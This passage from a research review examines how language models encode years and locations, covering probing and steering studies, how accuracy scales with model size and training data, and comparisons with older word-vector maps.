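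The change also damaged the answers, whose overlap with the expected answers fell from 0.91 to 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1. Changing random features lowered it only to 0.74. With no features changed, the model scored 0.51 when asked about the most recent case, so the change removed more than the instruction to consider 2020. Changing only the five most influential features still removed the preference and did less damage, with an overlap of 0.56.

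The comparison with random features was much less clear in the other two models. In Qwen3-4B, changing the chosen features shrank the preference for the 2020 answer from 12.0 points to 1.5, but changing random features also shrank it to 3.6. In Llama 3.2 1B, changing random features ruined nearly all the answers. Only the Gemma results give good evidence that the model depends on the chosen features in particular.

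### Distance from the present

A model could also represent a year by how far it lies from now. Li, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *The Other Mind*, asked 12 models to rate the similarity of pairs of years between 1525 and 2524 on a scale from 0 to 1. They compared the ratings, and later the activations, with three measures of distance between years i and j:

- Numeric distance: d_log = |log i − log j|
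- Edit distance: d_lev = the fewest single-digit insertions, deletions or replacements that turn i into j
- Reference distance: d_ref = |log a − log b| if both years lie on the same side of a reference year R, and log a + log b if they lie on opposite sides, where a = |R − i| and b = |R − j|

With R set to 2025 and natural logarithms, three pairs of years come out as follows.

| Years | Numeric | Edit | Reference |
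|---|---|---|---|
| 1615 and 1625 | 0.006 | 1 | 0.02 |
| 2005 and 2015 | 0.005 | 1 | 0.69 |
| 2015 and 2035 | 0.010 | 1 | 4.61 |

The reference measure assigns a much larger distance to a decade near the present than to a decade in the seventeenth century. This follows the Weber-Fechner law of human perception, under which differences seem smaller the further a quantity is from a reference point.

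Li and colleagues trained linear probes for all three distances at each layer of ten open models, reading the activation at the last token of the similarity question. In the Qwen2.5 models, the score for numeric distance rises in the early layers. The score for reference distance rises in the middle layers and peaks late, while the score for numeric distance drops sharply. The Llama 3 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters mainly encode numeric distance. In the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions, reference distance catches up by the final layers, but numeric distance stays readable. Edit distance also becomes prominent in the later layers of the largest model in each family, so the digits are still encoded after the models have processed their meaning.

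Probes can read numeric distance from the activations of the two smallest Llama models, but none of the three distances explains any of the variation in those models' ratings. Reference distance fits the ratings best in six of the 12 models, including Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-4o. Edit distance fits slightly better in Qwen2.5-7B and 32B, as does numeric distance in Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen2.5-1.5B. In GPT-4o, reference distance also fits best when the prompt calls the same figures "numbers" instead of "years", so the result may not be specific to years.

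The researchers fixed the reference year R at 2025 for every model. They argued that a model's ratings mix the numeric, textual and temporal properties of a year, so the best-fitting R might not reflect only the year the model treats as the present. As a separate check, they looked for the neighboring years that each model rated least similar to one another, which should lie near its reference point. The result was fairly clear for five models: 2010 for Llama-3.1-70B, 2011 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 2012 for Qwen2.5-14B, 2020 for Qwen2.5-72B and 2024 for GPT-4o.

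These estimates vary a good deal, and the layer probes cannot show which is right. Over all pairs of years tested, about 94% of the variation in reference distance comes from whether the two years lie on the same side of 2025. Moving R from 2025 to 2010 would change whether they lie on the same side for only about 3% of pairs. A probe could therefore score well just by detecting whether one year is in the past and the other in the future. The late rise in the Qwen models is good evidence of a division near the present, but weaker evidence that the activations compress distant years logarithmically.

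The late peak may also arise because Chu and colleagues read activations at the end of the prompt, since in many models the rating itself follows reference distance. Van Adrichem and colleagues read the activation at the year's own last token and found that by layer 4 it held information that could control tense. Setting the attention or MLP outputs to zero in five consecutive layers at a time changed the tense most in early layers at the year's tokens and in late layers at the final token. So information about past and future seems to start at the year and reach the end of the prompt in later layers, much as facts about a named subject do.

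### Which year the model treats as the present

For each model, van Adrichem and colleagues found the first year for which the present or future tense becomes more likely than the past. In 13 base models (those without instruction training), this year differed from the end of the training data by an average of 0.85 years. It also follows the verb tenses in the training data. Between two stages of OLMo2-1B's training, the model's year moved from 2021 to 2023, while the year found by counting which verbs follow "In [year] there" in the training data moved from 2020 to 2024.

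Asking a model directly for the current year gives different results. The base version of OLMo2-1B gave answers averaging 2011, with a standard deviation of 15 years across ten phrasings. After instruction training, it answered 2023 every time. The layers and tokens that influenced the answer changed with the phrasing of the question, and the first token of the prompt was often the most influential, even when it had nothing to do with time.

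The team then tried to move both years in versions of OLMo2-1B. For the second row of the table, they fine-tuned on instruction data in which they had shifted every four-digit number by a constant. For the last two rows, they directly edited a few MLP weights.

| Method | Year the model states | Year implied by verb tense |
|---|---|---|
| Target year in the system prompt, 351 targets | exactly right for 94.6% | exactly right for 1.7% |
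| Fine-tuning on shifted years, 8 targets | within 1 year for all | within 3 years for three |
| Editing the stated year, 8 targets | exactly right for all | stayed at 2020–2023 |
| Editing links between years and tenses, 8 targets | stayed at 2022–2023 | within 6 years for all |

The system prompt result comes from a model whose fine-tuning data included such prompts. Among nine newer models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen3.5 families, the best moved the tense year correctly for 53.3% of targets, although it output the right year every time.

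A model can therefore state one year as the present while using grammar that fits another. This complicates the idea of a single reference year in *The Other Mind*. The models in that paper were instruction-tuned, so their similarity ratings could depend on either of these presents or on something specific to the rating task. Repeating the layer probes with a different year in the system prompt would show whether the division near 2025 moves with that year.

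### Years and the events in them

If written and recalled dates share a representation, some of the same features should respond to "2020" and to events of 2020. Govindan and colleagues report such features. Among those active at the tokens of particular years, one in layer 4 of Gemma 2 2B is described as "names of politicians and celebrities", and one in layer 7 relates to the coronavirus pandemic. Stronger examples appear in layer 14. The researchers found both the numerical form of a year and its meaning in layers 4 to 7, although they had expected early layers to handle only the form and later layers to add the meaning.

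These labels come from automatic descriptions, which the researchers did not check for accuracy. They did give the model the names of people, places and events associated with each year from 2015 to 2024, and several features responded mainly to items from one or two neighboring years. However, they rescaled each feature's average responses to run from 0 to 1, which would make a weak preference for one year look as strong as a decisive one.

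Changing the features from layer 12 upward made the "most recent" answer overtake the answer for the stated year in four of the five years tested, and did less damage than changing the early features. Amplifying the features for a chosen year worked less well, moving the answers only part of the way toward those for that year when the question asked about the most recent case.

The verb-tense experiment gives less reason to expect a shared representation. Van Adrichem and colleagues replaced the year with one of 29 event descriptions, such as the Snowden revelations of 2013 or the Winter Olympics of 2026. If the model recalled the date and treated it like a written date, it should have preferred the present or future tense for events after the end of its training data. All four versions of OLMo2 preferred the past tense throughout.

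This test is quite weak, because only seven of the events fall after 2023. The prompt for one of them, the 2024 election won by Trump, is worded exactly like the prompt for 2016. Another is the 2025 release of DeepSeek, which is too recent to be in the models' training data. "During", the word that opens most of the prompts, may also favor the past tense whatever follows it. The team did not probe the activations at the event names, so the models may have recalled some of the dates without using them to choose a verb.

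### How the two kinds of date compare

The clearest difference between written dates and names is timing. OLMo2-7B can use a written year to choose a tense from layer 4, about an eighth of the way through the network, while probes for a historical figure's year of death keep improving until about the middle. Some of this gap arises because tense depends only on whether the year is before or after the present, while a good R² for year of death requires fairly accurate dates over three thousand years. Still, one would expect written years to be usable earlier, because the digits supply the date and the model has nothing to retrieve. Precise comparisons of written dates emerge later, and in Qwen2.5 they become readable at roughly the depth where the curve for names flattens.

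Information about time seems to take a similar route through the network for names and written years, from the last token of the name or year in early layers to the end of the prompt in later ones. It is still unknown whether "1321" and "Dante", who died that year, ever point in the same direction in the residual stream. The features that Govindan and colleagues found suggest some overlap for recent years. Fitting a probe to written years and then applying it to names would test this much more directly, but none of these five studies did so.

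## How accuracy changes with model size and training data

Researchers who probed language models for geography before 2023 worked with small models and recovered poor maps. In *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021) collected the names of 3,527 cities with at least 100,000 inhabitants and put each name into short sentences such as "He lives in X". They tested GPT-2 along with BERT and RoBERTa, which learn by filling in masked words and can use the text on both sides of a name. For each model, they averaged a city's activations over the last four layers and fitted a linear probe to predict the city's coordinates. For comparison, they ran the same probe on Word2Vec, which assigns each word one fixed vector.

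| Model | Average error for cities (km) |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 4,498 |
| RoBERTa, base | 4,148 |
| RoBERTa, large | 3,686 |
| BERT, base | 3,780 |
| BERT, large | 3,077 |
| Word2Vec | 3,447 |
| Same probes, coordinates shuffled among cities | 6,870–7,070 |

An error of 3,000 km often leaves a city on the right continent but in the wrong country. Liétard and colleagues concluded that the models encode only limited geographic information. Only the large version of BERT beat Word2Vec, and it lost that lead when they used a small neural network as the probe. Still, going from the base to the large version cut the error by 19% for BERT and 11% for RoBERTa. Gurnee and Tegmark later suggested that the result was probably disappointing because the models were small. The largest model Liétard and colleagues tested had about 345 million parameters, roughly 1/200 as many as Llama-2-70B.

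### Three sizes of Llama-2

Gurnee and Tegmark's linear probes for Llama-2 improve with each increase in model size on all six lists. The table gives R² at 60% depth and the fall in unexplained variance (1 − R²) from the smallest model to the largest.

| Names | 7B | 13B | 70B | Fall in unexplained variance, 7B to 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 0.881 | 0.896 | 0.911 | 25% |
| United States places | 0.799 | 0.825 | 0.864 | 32% |
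| New York City places | 0.219 | 0.237 | 0.359 | 18% |
| Historical figures | 0.785 | 0.804 | 0.835 | 23% |
| Artworks | 0.788 | 0.806 | 0.885 | 46% |
| Headlines | 0.564 | 0.645 | 0.746 | 42% |

For world places, R² rises from 0.881 in the smallest model to 0.911 in the largest. The gain is small because the starting score leaves little room to rise, but it reduces the unexplained variance by about a quarter, from 0.119 to 0.089.

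Artworks and headlines gain the most from larger models. A probe can place a French village or date a pharaoh fairly well from broad information, since the country or century accounts for nearly all the variation in those lists. Dating a song to 1971 takes more specific information, because all the artworks come from the same seventy years and the creator's name narrows the date to a career at best. This suggests that larger models mainly add facts about individual works and events. They probably correct some broad mistakes too. The probe on Llama-2-7B leaves 12% of the variation in world coordinates unexplained, and position within countries accounts for too little of that variation to explain most of the gap.

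Probe accuracy on headlines may also rise with model size because a larger model carries more of a headline's meaning to the last word, where the probe reads it, even if the model has not learned more dates.

R² also rises with model size when the probes are neural networks, from 0.897 to 0.926 for world places and from 0.746 to 0.884 for artworks. The small model is therefore unlikely to hold the same information in a form that a linear probe can't read.

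The New York results are the hardest to interpret. Gurnee and Tegmark noted that the largest model has its best relative performance there, and suggested that large enough models could eventually form detailed maps of single cities. *How High Is 0.6?* tested how well spelling alone predicts location, by fitting probes to counts of the two- to four-character sequences in each name.

| Names | R² from spelling alone | Share of the remainder recovered, 7B | Share of the remainder recovered, 70B |
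|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 0.61 | 70% | 77% |
| United States places | 0.46 | 63% | 75% |
| New York City places | 0.33 | −17% | 4% |
| Historical figures | 0.60 | 46% | 58% |
| Artworks | 0.16 | 75% | 86% |
| Headlines | 0.45 | 21% | 54% |

For New York, the 95% interval for spelling runs from 0.29 to 0.37, which includes the 70B model's 0.359. The improvement with size could therefore come from better use of borough names and numbers, even if the models have no map of the city. This explanation is much less likely for artworks, because spelling predicts so little there.

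### Large errors and local order

The largest Llama-2 model's proximity error on world places is no lower than the smallest model's. These errors come from probes whose training data include every country, state or period.

| Names | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 0.071 | 0.068 | 0.071 |
| United States places | 0.144 | 0.144 | 0.121 |
| New York City places | 0.331 | 0.319 | 0.262 |
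| Historical figures | 0.129 | 0.121 | 0.115 |
| Artworks | 0.147 | 0.141 | 0.105 |
| Headlines | 0.258 | 0.223 | 0.182 |

Unexplained variance for world places falls by a quarter while this error stays flat, probably partly because R² squares the errors. Moving one town's predicted latitude from 40 degrees off to 10 removes 1,500 from the sum of squared errors, more than perfecting the predictions for fifty towns that were each 5 degrees off. The larger model may make fewer very large errors.

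The proximity error also depends on how it is averaged. Gurnee and Tegmark computed it for each country and then averaged over countries, so a country with few places in the dataset counts as much as the United States. Improvements in countries with many places would barely change the average. When they averaged over types of place instead, the error fell slightly, from 0.120 to 0.113.

Proximity error is also relative. If a larger model places all the Belgian towns more tightly around Belgium, the prediction for each town moves closer to the truth, but so do the predictions for its neighbors, and the order among them can remain as inaccurate as before.

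For smaller areas, the proximity error does fall as models get larger, by 16% for American places and 21% for New York. Gurnee and Tegmark conjecture that models represent location with a mesh of reference points at several levels of detail, and that larger models add more points and finer levels, such as neighborhoods. These results fit that conjecture, but the spelling clues could also explain the gain for New York, so the American places are better evidence for it.

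### Smaller models and other families

*On the Scaling Laws of Geographical Representation in Language Models* (Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot, 2024) extended the comparison to much smaller models and to 11 families. The researchers took 39,504 names from the world list, kept 20% for testing, and put each name into the question "Where is X in the world?" They trained a linear probe on the activation at the name's last token. They reported the best layer for each model.

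Six of the families predict the next token: GPT-2, OPT, Pythia, GPT-Neo, Llama-2 and the multilingual mGPT. In these models, only the words "Where is" can affect the activation at the name. The other five families can use the whole question: BERT, RoBERTa, ELECTRA, DeBERTa-v3 and the multilingual XLM-R.

R² rises consistently with size in both kinds of model, and even tiny models produce a recognizable map. But size is not the only factor, since BERT-Large, with 336 million parameters, is as accurate as Pythia-1B, which is three times larger. XLM-R scores lower than comparable models, and mGPT scores slightly lower than Pythia models of the same size, even though multilingual text presumably mentions a wider range of places. A multilingual model must spread its parameters over many languages, and the test names come from English Wikipedia, so the test may not reflect what the model has learned.

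### Which countries gain

Godey and colleagues found that the error falls on every continent as Pythia models grow, but that the gaps between continents do not close significantly. They measured this inequality with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for incomes. They averaged the squared errors for each country and compared every pair of countries:

G = Σᵢⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| ÷ (2N Σᵢ xᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the average error for country i, and N is the number of countries. G is 0 if every country has the same error and approaches 1 if a few countries account for nearly all the error. G rises with model size, and Godey and colleagues conclude that larger models are more geographically biased. The formula in their paper lacks the 2, which would let G go above 1 but doesn't change this trend.

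That conclusion depends on measuring inequality in proportion to the total error. Suppose a small model has an average error of 100 in one country and 200 in another, and a larger model has errors of 30 and 120. The error falls in both countries and the gap between them narrows from 100 to 90, yet G rises from 0.17 to 0.30. A rising G means that the error shrinks by a larger proportion in the countries where predictions were already more accurate, even if predictions improve everywhere.

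Chance may contribute too. Once most predictions are good, one large error can dominate the average for a country with only a few test places.

To look for causes, Godey and colleagues counted country names in 3.5 million samples from the Pile, the text that Pythia models are trained on. They found 15 million matches, covering 98% of the countries. Errors tend to be smaller for places whose country is named more often, but the correlation is mild and isn't statistically significant for the smallest model. Counting the names of the places themselves would be more direct, but many are ambiguous, such as that of the Swiss town of Fully. A country's count is the same for its famous cities and its obscure villages, which may be one reason the correlation is weak.

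Northern places also have smaller errors than southern ones, though this correlation slowly weakens as the models grow. Population is unrelated to error. The probe may cause some of the disparity because it is trained on a list biased toward the English-speaking world. Its weights will therefore suit those countries best, regardless of what the model has learned about other countries.

### Wider activations

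Larger models usually have longer activations, so their probes have more weights and may score higher even if the activations contain no more relevant information. Llama-2-70B's activations, for example, are twice as long as Llama-2-7B's. Godey and colleagues tested the effect of length by joining each activation to a copy of itself, which doubles its length without adding information. Scores fell slightly in every model, and they concluded that length alone doesn't explain why larger models score higher.

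This check is weaker than it looks because copying the activation has the same effect as halving the ridge coefficient λ. If the probe puts weights u on the original activation and v on the copy, its prediction depends only on their sum, w = u + v. For a given w, the ridge penalty λ(‖u‖² + ‖v‖²) is smallest when u = v = w/2, where it equals λ‖w‖²/2. The copy gives the probe no new directions to combine, whereas a longer activation from a larger model does.

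Barenholtz used a better control when comparing Pythia-2.8B with Llama-2-7B, reducing both models' activations to 300 principal components so that the probes had the same number of weights. For latitude, R² dropped from 0.76 to 0.74 in Pythia and from 0.88 to 0.86 in Llama-2, so the gap stayed at 0.12. The gaps for longitude and year of death hardly changed either. The number of weights in the probe therefore explains little of Llama-2-7B's advantage over Pythia-2.8B.

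### The amount and kind of training text

Gurnee and Tegmark call the accuracy gap between Llama-2 and Pythia especially striking. They suspect it comes from the training text, because Llama-2 models learned from 2 trillion tokens and Pythia models from 300 billion. The largest Pythia model they tested has 6.9 billion parameters, almost as many as the smallest Llama-2, so parameter count can't explain a gap between those two.

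In Barenholtz's comparison, the median error for places is 1,192 km in Pythia-2.8B and 758 km in Llama-2-7B. For year of death, it is 124 years in Pythia and 84 in Llama-2. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of model size from that of training data, because the Llama model has 2.5 times as many parameters and was trained on nearly seven times as much text.

Research on other kinds of facts suggests that more training text should help. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) counted how often the subject and object of a fact, such as a country and its capital, appear together in the training data of OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion parameters. It then tested whether one linear formula could map the subject's representation to the object's for a whole type of fact. Such a formula was very likely to work once the average count passed a threshold,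 even early in training. If locations behave similarly, many more towns will pass the threshold in a model trained on seven times as much text. However, the study did not test coordinates, and a town's location may depend on many weaker associations instead of one pair of words.

The kind of model and training text can matter more than a doubling in size, at least when a model has to write out coordinates. In *Are Large Language Models Geospatially Knowledgeable?*, Bhandari, Anastasopoulos and Pfoser (2023) asked OPT and first-generation LLaMA models for the coordinates of the 3,527 cities that Liétard and colleagues had used. They tried two wordings and put three worked examples before each question. The models answered for 98 or 99% of the cities.

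| Model | Error with "geo-coordinates" (km) | Error with "latitude and longitude" (km) |
|---|---|---|
| OPT, 6.7B | 7,714 | 7,304 |
| OPT, 13B | 6,830 | 6,052 |
| LLaMA, 7B | 1,634 | 1,469 |
| LLaMA, 13B | 1,069 | 1,634 |

At similar sizes, LLaMA's error is roughly a fifth of OPT's. Increasing model size to 13 billion parameters reduces the error by 11 to 35% in three of the four comparisons, but raises it by 11% in the fourth. Bhandari and colleagues attribute the differences between model families to architecture, design decisions and training data, but could not separate the effects of these factors.

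OPT's written answers are about as far off as the probe predictions Liétard and colleagues got when they shuffled the coordinates. Yet Godey and colleagues could decode locations from OPT's activations. A model may therefore have usable information about a city's location but fail to express it as coordinates, so written answers are a poor substitute for a probe when comparing what models represent.

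Without the worked examples, the errors were smaller, but OPT gave answers for only 18 to 43% of the cities. Those may well have been the cities on which it was most accurate.

### How far any study isolates size

Comparisons within one model family come closest to isolating the effect of size. All the Pythia models were trained on the same text, and all three Llama-2 models were trained on the same number of tokens. Accuracy rises with size in both families, so differences in the amount of training text can't explain the whole trend.

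Even there, models with more parameters also have more layers, longer activation vectors or both, and none of these experiments varies one while holding the other fixed. They also use only one training run for each size, so a small difference between two neighboring sizes could be due to chance.

Training every model on the same amount of text also gives larger models fewer tokens per parameter. Llama-2-7B was trained on about 286 tokens per parameter and Llama-2-70B on about 29. The larger model would probably still benefit from more text, in which case the comparison understates how much its size could improve accuracy.

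*Textual Supervision Enhances Geospatial Representations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) probed three image models trained on the same data to match images with captions. R² for the location of landmarks was 0.53 with 87 million parameters, 0.70 with 300 million and 0.73 with 600 million. The smallest model also divides images into coarser patches, which may account for part of the gain from 0.53 to 0.70. A fourth model with a billion parameters, trained on the same data but without captions and for fewer steps, reached only 0.39. Size evidently helps in image models too, but the fourth model's size did not make up for its different training.

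### Newer models

Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, didn't find the same rise with model size in newer models. They probed 17 models with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters, including models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 series, and decoded latitude and longitude from all of them, with R² between 0.43 and 0.68.

| Model | R² for latitude | R² for longitude |
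|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.53 | 0.43 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.46 | 0.64 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.56 | 0.67 |

This is weak evidence against the earlier trend, because the test used only 45 world cities. In each round, the probe was trained on 36 cities and tested on the other nine. Having so few training examples probably limits the score more than the model's knowledge does, which would also explain why these models score well below Llama-2-7B's 0.88. Even the smallest model's training data probably covers most of these cities well, so the test leaves out the less famous places where extra capacity should matter most.

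Wu and colleagues also mixed base and instruction-tuned models and ran the largest at reduced numerical precision. Rerunning the full world list on the Qwen3 series would be a much better test, although they caution that its models also come from separate training runs that may differ in data and methods.

Their main experiment gives a reason to be cautious about trends with model size in general. They steered models toward concepts such as Paris by adding a direction to the residual stream, and the effect at first seemed to grow steadily from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. But the length of the residual stream vector differs between models, so adding a fixed amount changes it by a different proportion in each. Once they adjusted for this and used separate concepts to choose the layer and strength, they no longer found a significant trend, though they could not rule out a moderate increase.

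For time, the newer evidence comes mostly from model behavior. *Factual Knowledge in Language Models* (2025) tested whether 18 models assign a fact a higher probability when the context gives a date at which it was true. Even models with fewer than 500 million parameters beat chance, and performance improves with size. The five best models chose correctly in 72 to 83% of comparisons, and the largest, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, scored highest. Li and colleagues also report that larger models make more human-like judgments about the similarity of years. Both results are consistent with the improvement in the Llama-2 probes, but neither shows that a date is easier to decode from a larger model's activations.

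### Gradual improvement or sudden jumps

The probing results show little sign that geographic information appears suddenly at a particular model size. Godey and colleagues found some in every model they tested, and accuracy improved steadily with size. The table compares the rate of improvement across the three Llama-2 models. Because the step from 13 to 70 billion parameters is much larger than the step from 7 to 13 billion, the table gives the average fall in unexplained variance per doubling of size for each step.

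| Names | 7B to 13B | 13B to 70B |
|---|---|---|
| World places | 14% | 6% |
| United States places | 14% | 10% |
| New York City places | 3% | 7% |
| Historical figures | 10% | 7% |
| Artworks | 9% | 19% |
| Headlines | 21% | 13% |

On four of the lists, accuracy improves less with each doubling of model size. On the artworks and New York lists, the gains grow instead, and most of the improvement comes above 13 billion parameters. Three sizes aren't enough to tell whether that reflects a jump, a gradual acceleration or ordinary variation between training runs.

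A smooth average across model sizes could hide abrupt changes for individual names, just as it could across layers. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* reports a threshold for other facts, which makes this plausible. Tracking the error for each place across the Pythia models would test it, ideally with several training runs at each size to separate real jumps from chance.

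## What a high probe score shows: comparisons with word vectors and held-out regions

Probe accuracy rises with depth and model size, but researchers disagree about what this means. The activations may increasingly encode a map and a timeline, or the model may only be getting better at sorting names into countries and centuries, which would raise R² almost as much.

Gurnee and Tegmark asked whether language models learn "superficial statistics" or a coherent picture of the world, and concluded that their results support the latter. They describe the representations of space and time as basic ingredients of a world model, but add that a map and a timeline are not a causal model of how the world works.

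The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus accepted the results but rejected the conclusion in a post soon after the paper appeared. Marcus argued that what people write about a place correlates with its location, so a similar correlation inside a language model is not the same as a map. The post also quotes objections from Ernie Davis, Marcus's co-author on a book about AI. In the paper's main figure, the probe places a fair number of North American cities in the Atlantic Ocean. Davis suggested asking the model for the distance between one of those cities and a correctly placed one, and bet "very long odds" that its answer would not match the probe's positions. Davis also remarked that the probe's longitude runs from −180 to 180 degrees without connecting the two ends.

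Some of this criticism applies to the probe more than to the model. Gurnee and Tegmark trained the probe to output longitude as a single number, so it could not treat 180° east and 180° west as the same meridian. The probe may place cities in the Atlantic because it is linear and adds up clues. If a name like Plymouth has both English and American associations, the sum can fall between the two countries. Davis's distance test is harder to answer because it concerns whether the model uses the positions at all, which a probe score can't settle. Gurnee and Tegmark's evidence that the model uses them comes from individual neurons, which the next section covers.

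### A probe that adds up countries

Gurnee and Tegmark themselves explain how a probe could draw a good world map from a model that has none. Suppose the activations have a separate direction u(c) for each country c, with length 1 and at right angles to all the others. A place has a value of 1 along its own country's direction and 0 along the rest. The probe can then use the weights

w = Σ lat(c) · u(c)

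where lat(c) is the latitude of the country's center and the sum runs over all countries. For a Norwegian town, every term except Norway's is zero, so the probe outputs the latitude of the center of Norway, about 64°. It gives the same answer for Oslo and for Tromsø, which is inside the Arctic Circle. Nothing in this model relates Norway to Italy. The probe learns from its training labels that one is north of the other.

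A probe that predicted only the average coordinates of each place's country would score higher than every Llama-2 model. Its R² would be 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, compared with 0.911 for both together in Llama-2-70B. Barenholtz calculated that differences between centuries account for 99.6% of the variation in year of death, so a probe that predicted only the average year for each century would have an R² of almost 1.

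Barenholtz also replaced each of Llama-2-7B's predictions with the average prediction for all places in the same country. This discards the probe's information about position within countries, yet R² rose from 0.88 to 0.93 for latitude and 0.94 for longitude. Averaging predictions within centuries raised R² for year of death from 0.78 to 0.94. R² alone therefore can't show whether a model represents where places are within countries or only which country each place is in.

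### Changing the probe

Gurnee and Tegmark's neural-network probes did little better than the linear ones, raising R² for world places by at most 0.02. This isn't evidence for or against the country example, because a linear probe can read country directions.

A probe with thousands of weights can also memorize a lot. Gurnee and Tegmark therefore fitted probes to only the largest principal components of the activations, which cut the number of weights by a factor of 100 to 1,000. As they added components, the Spearman correlation rose much faster than R². They infer that the order of places and dates is among the model's most prominent features, and that the probe needs the extra weights mainly to convert the model's scale into degrees or years.

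This is good evidence that the probe doesn't assemble its map from thousands of tiny accidental patterns. But Barenholtz found that country membership predicts a fifth to a quarter of the variance in the activations for place names in Llama-2-7B and Pythia-2.8B, so the largest components probably contain it too. Country alone is enough to put most places in roughly the right order, which would produce a high Spearman correlation without a map.

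### Leaving out a country, a decade or a kind of place

If a model represented each country with its own unrelated direction, a probe trained without any Norwegian places could not locate Norway. Gurnee and Tegmark tested this by leaving out one country at a time, and did the same with states, New York boroughs, centuries, decades and years. In a separate experiment, they left out one type of entity, such as natural places or books. The table gives the proximity error for Llama-2-70B. An error of 0.5 is chance level.

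| Names | Group | Group included | Group left out | Type included | Type left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | country | 0.071 | 0.164 | 0.113 | 0.147 |
| United States places | state | 0.121 | 0.188 | 0.173 | 0.203 |
| New York City places | borough | 0.262 | 0.433 | 0.266 | 0.322 |
| Historical figures | century | 0.115 | 0.119 | 0.149 | 0.149 |
| Artworks | decade | 0.105 | 0.122 | 0.159 | 0.271 |
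| Headlines | year | 0.182 | 0.200 | 0.144 | 0.219 |

The error for world places more than doubles when a place's whole country is left out of the probe's training data, but it remains far below chance. When Gurnee and Tegmark plotted the predictions, a held-out country usually appeared in the right direction from the center of the training data, but at the wrong distance. They call this weak evidence that the model has learned its own coordinates and that the probe memorizes how to convert them into latitude and longitude.

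The experiment rules out a model that has only unrelated country directions, but as Gurnee and Tegmark acknowledge, it doesn't rule out overlapping groups. If the model marks both Norwegian and Swedish places as Scandinavian, a probe trained on Swedish places will put Norwegian towns near Sweden. The same goes for dates. Leaving out the 1970s barely affects the probe's results for artworks, but a song from 1975 presumably has a lot in common with songs from 1968 and 1982, which stay in the training data.

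Larger models do little better on held-out countries. The error is 0.170 for Llama-2-7B, 0.156 for the 13B model and 0.164 for the 70B model. For held-out American states it stays between 0.188 and 0.192, so the 70B model's additional information about American places seems to help mainly when the probe has been trained on examples from the same state. Larger models still do better on dates, with the error falling from 0.264 to 0.200 for held-out years of headlines and from 0.158 to 0.122 for held-out decades of artworks.

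The experiment with entity types tests whether the model has one latitude direction for cities and an unrelated one for lakes. When a type is held out, the errors for places rise only moderately, which makes completely separate directions unlikely. But the probe would transfer just as well if it relied on a country direction that Italian cities share with Italian lakes. Artworks transfer worst, though their predicted dates still come out in roughly the right order. Gurnee and Tegmark suspect that these predictions are shifted by a constant, because the different kinds of artwork are not spread evenly over the years.

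### Maps from word statistics before large language models

Marcus also argues in his post that the finding is old, and cites work from 2009 and 2017. In the 2009 paper, *Language Encodes Geographical Information*, Louwerse and Zwaan applied latent semantic analysis (LSA) to samples of three newspapers from the mid-1990s to get vectors for the names of 50 large American cities. LSA counts how often each word occurs in each paragraph and compresses the counts into 300 numbers per word, so that words from similar contexts get similar vectors. Louwerse and Zwaan then used multidimensional scaling to arrange the cities on a plane so that similar ones lie close together.

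One axis of the resulting plane correlated with longitude, at 0.29 to 0.61 depending on the newspaper, and the other with latitude, at 0.32 to 0.44. These correlations are weak, but the method uses no coordinates, so the arrangement can't come from a trained probe. Gatti et al. (2022), in *Spatial representations without spatial computations*, point out that the newspaper data could not show which axis was latitude or whether north and south were reversed. Someone has to supply that information, much as Gurnee and Tegmark's probe has to learn how to convert the model's scale into degrees.

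Gupta, Boleda and colleagues (2015), in *Distributional vectors encode referential attributes*, used a form of regression to predict hundreds of database entries about countries and cities, including their coordinates, from Word2Vec vectors. The distances between predicted positions had a correlation of 0.88 with the true distances for cities, but only 0.49 for countries. The method moved Nauru and French Polynesia from the Pacific to the Indian Ocean, where Mauritius and the Seychelles are, presumably because people write about all four in similar ways.

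The same regression predicted countries' telephone codes well, but this doesn't show that the vectors represent telephone codes. The codes follow regions, with numbers starting with 2 mostly in Africa and numbers starting with 4 in western and northern Europe, so a vector that identifies the region is enough to predict them. The method did worse than guessing the average for the ISO standard's numeric country codes, which are in roughly alphabetical order. A probe can therefore succeed on a property simply because the property correlates with something else in the vectors, and this could be true of latitude.

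Konkol, Brychcín and colleagues (2017), in *Geographical Evaluation of Word Embeddings*, compared many kinds of word vectors on the locations of 440 cities, 316 of them for testing. They avoided the problem with longitude that Davis raised by converting latitude φ and longitude λ into a point on a sphere:

(x, y, z) = (cos φ cos λ, cos φ sin λ, sin φ)

Places on either side of the 180° line are then close together, as they are on the globe. The best vectors, from LSA on Wikipedia, had an average error of 1,437 km, while random placement would give about 10,000 km. Many of the worst errors were for cities with a more famous namesake, such as Kobe, which shares its name with the basketball player Kobe Bryant. The cities tested were mostly well known and had one-word names, which partly explains why the errors are so much smaller than the 3,447 km that Liétard and colleagues found for Word2Vec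 on 3,527 cities.

Gurnee and Tegmark considered this research limited to a few hundred famous cities, with fairly weak correlations. That somewhat understates the work of Gupta and colleagues, who used 1,645 cities. But none of these studies tested word vectors on the names that Gurnee and Tegmark gave Llama-2, so none could show how close word vectors would come to Llama-2's score.

### Word vectors on the same names

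Barenholtz made that comparison for two of the six lists, world places and historical figures. The word vectors came from Word2Vec, GloVe and fastText, which all base each word's vector on the words it tends to occur with. Barenholtz averaged the vectors of the words in each name and fitted the same kind of linear probe on the same split of the data.

| Representation | R², world places | R², year of death |
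|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Word2Vec | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| fastText | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.88 | 0.79 |

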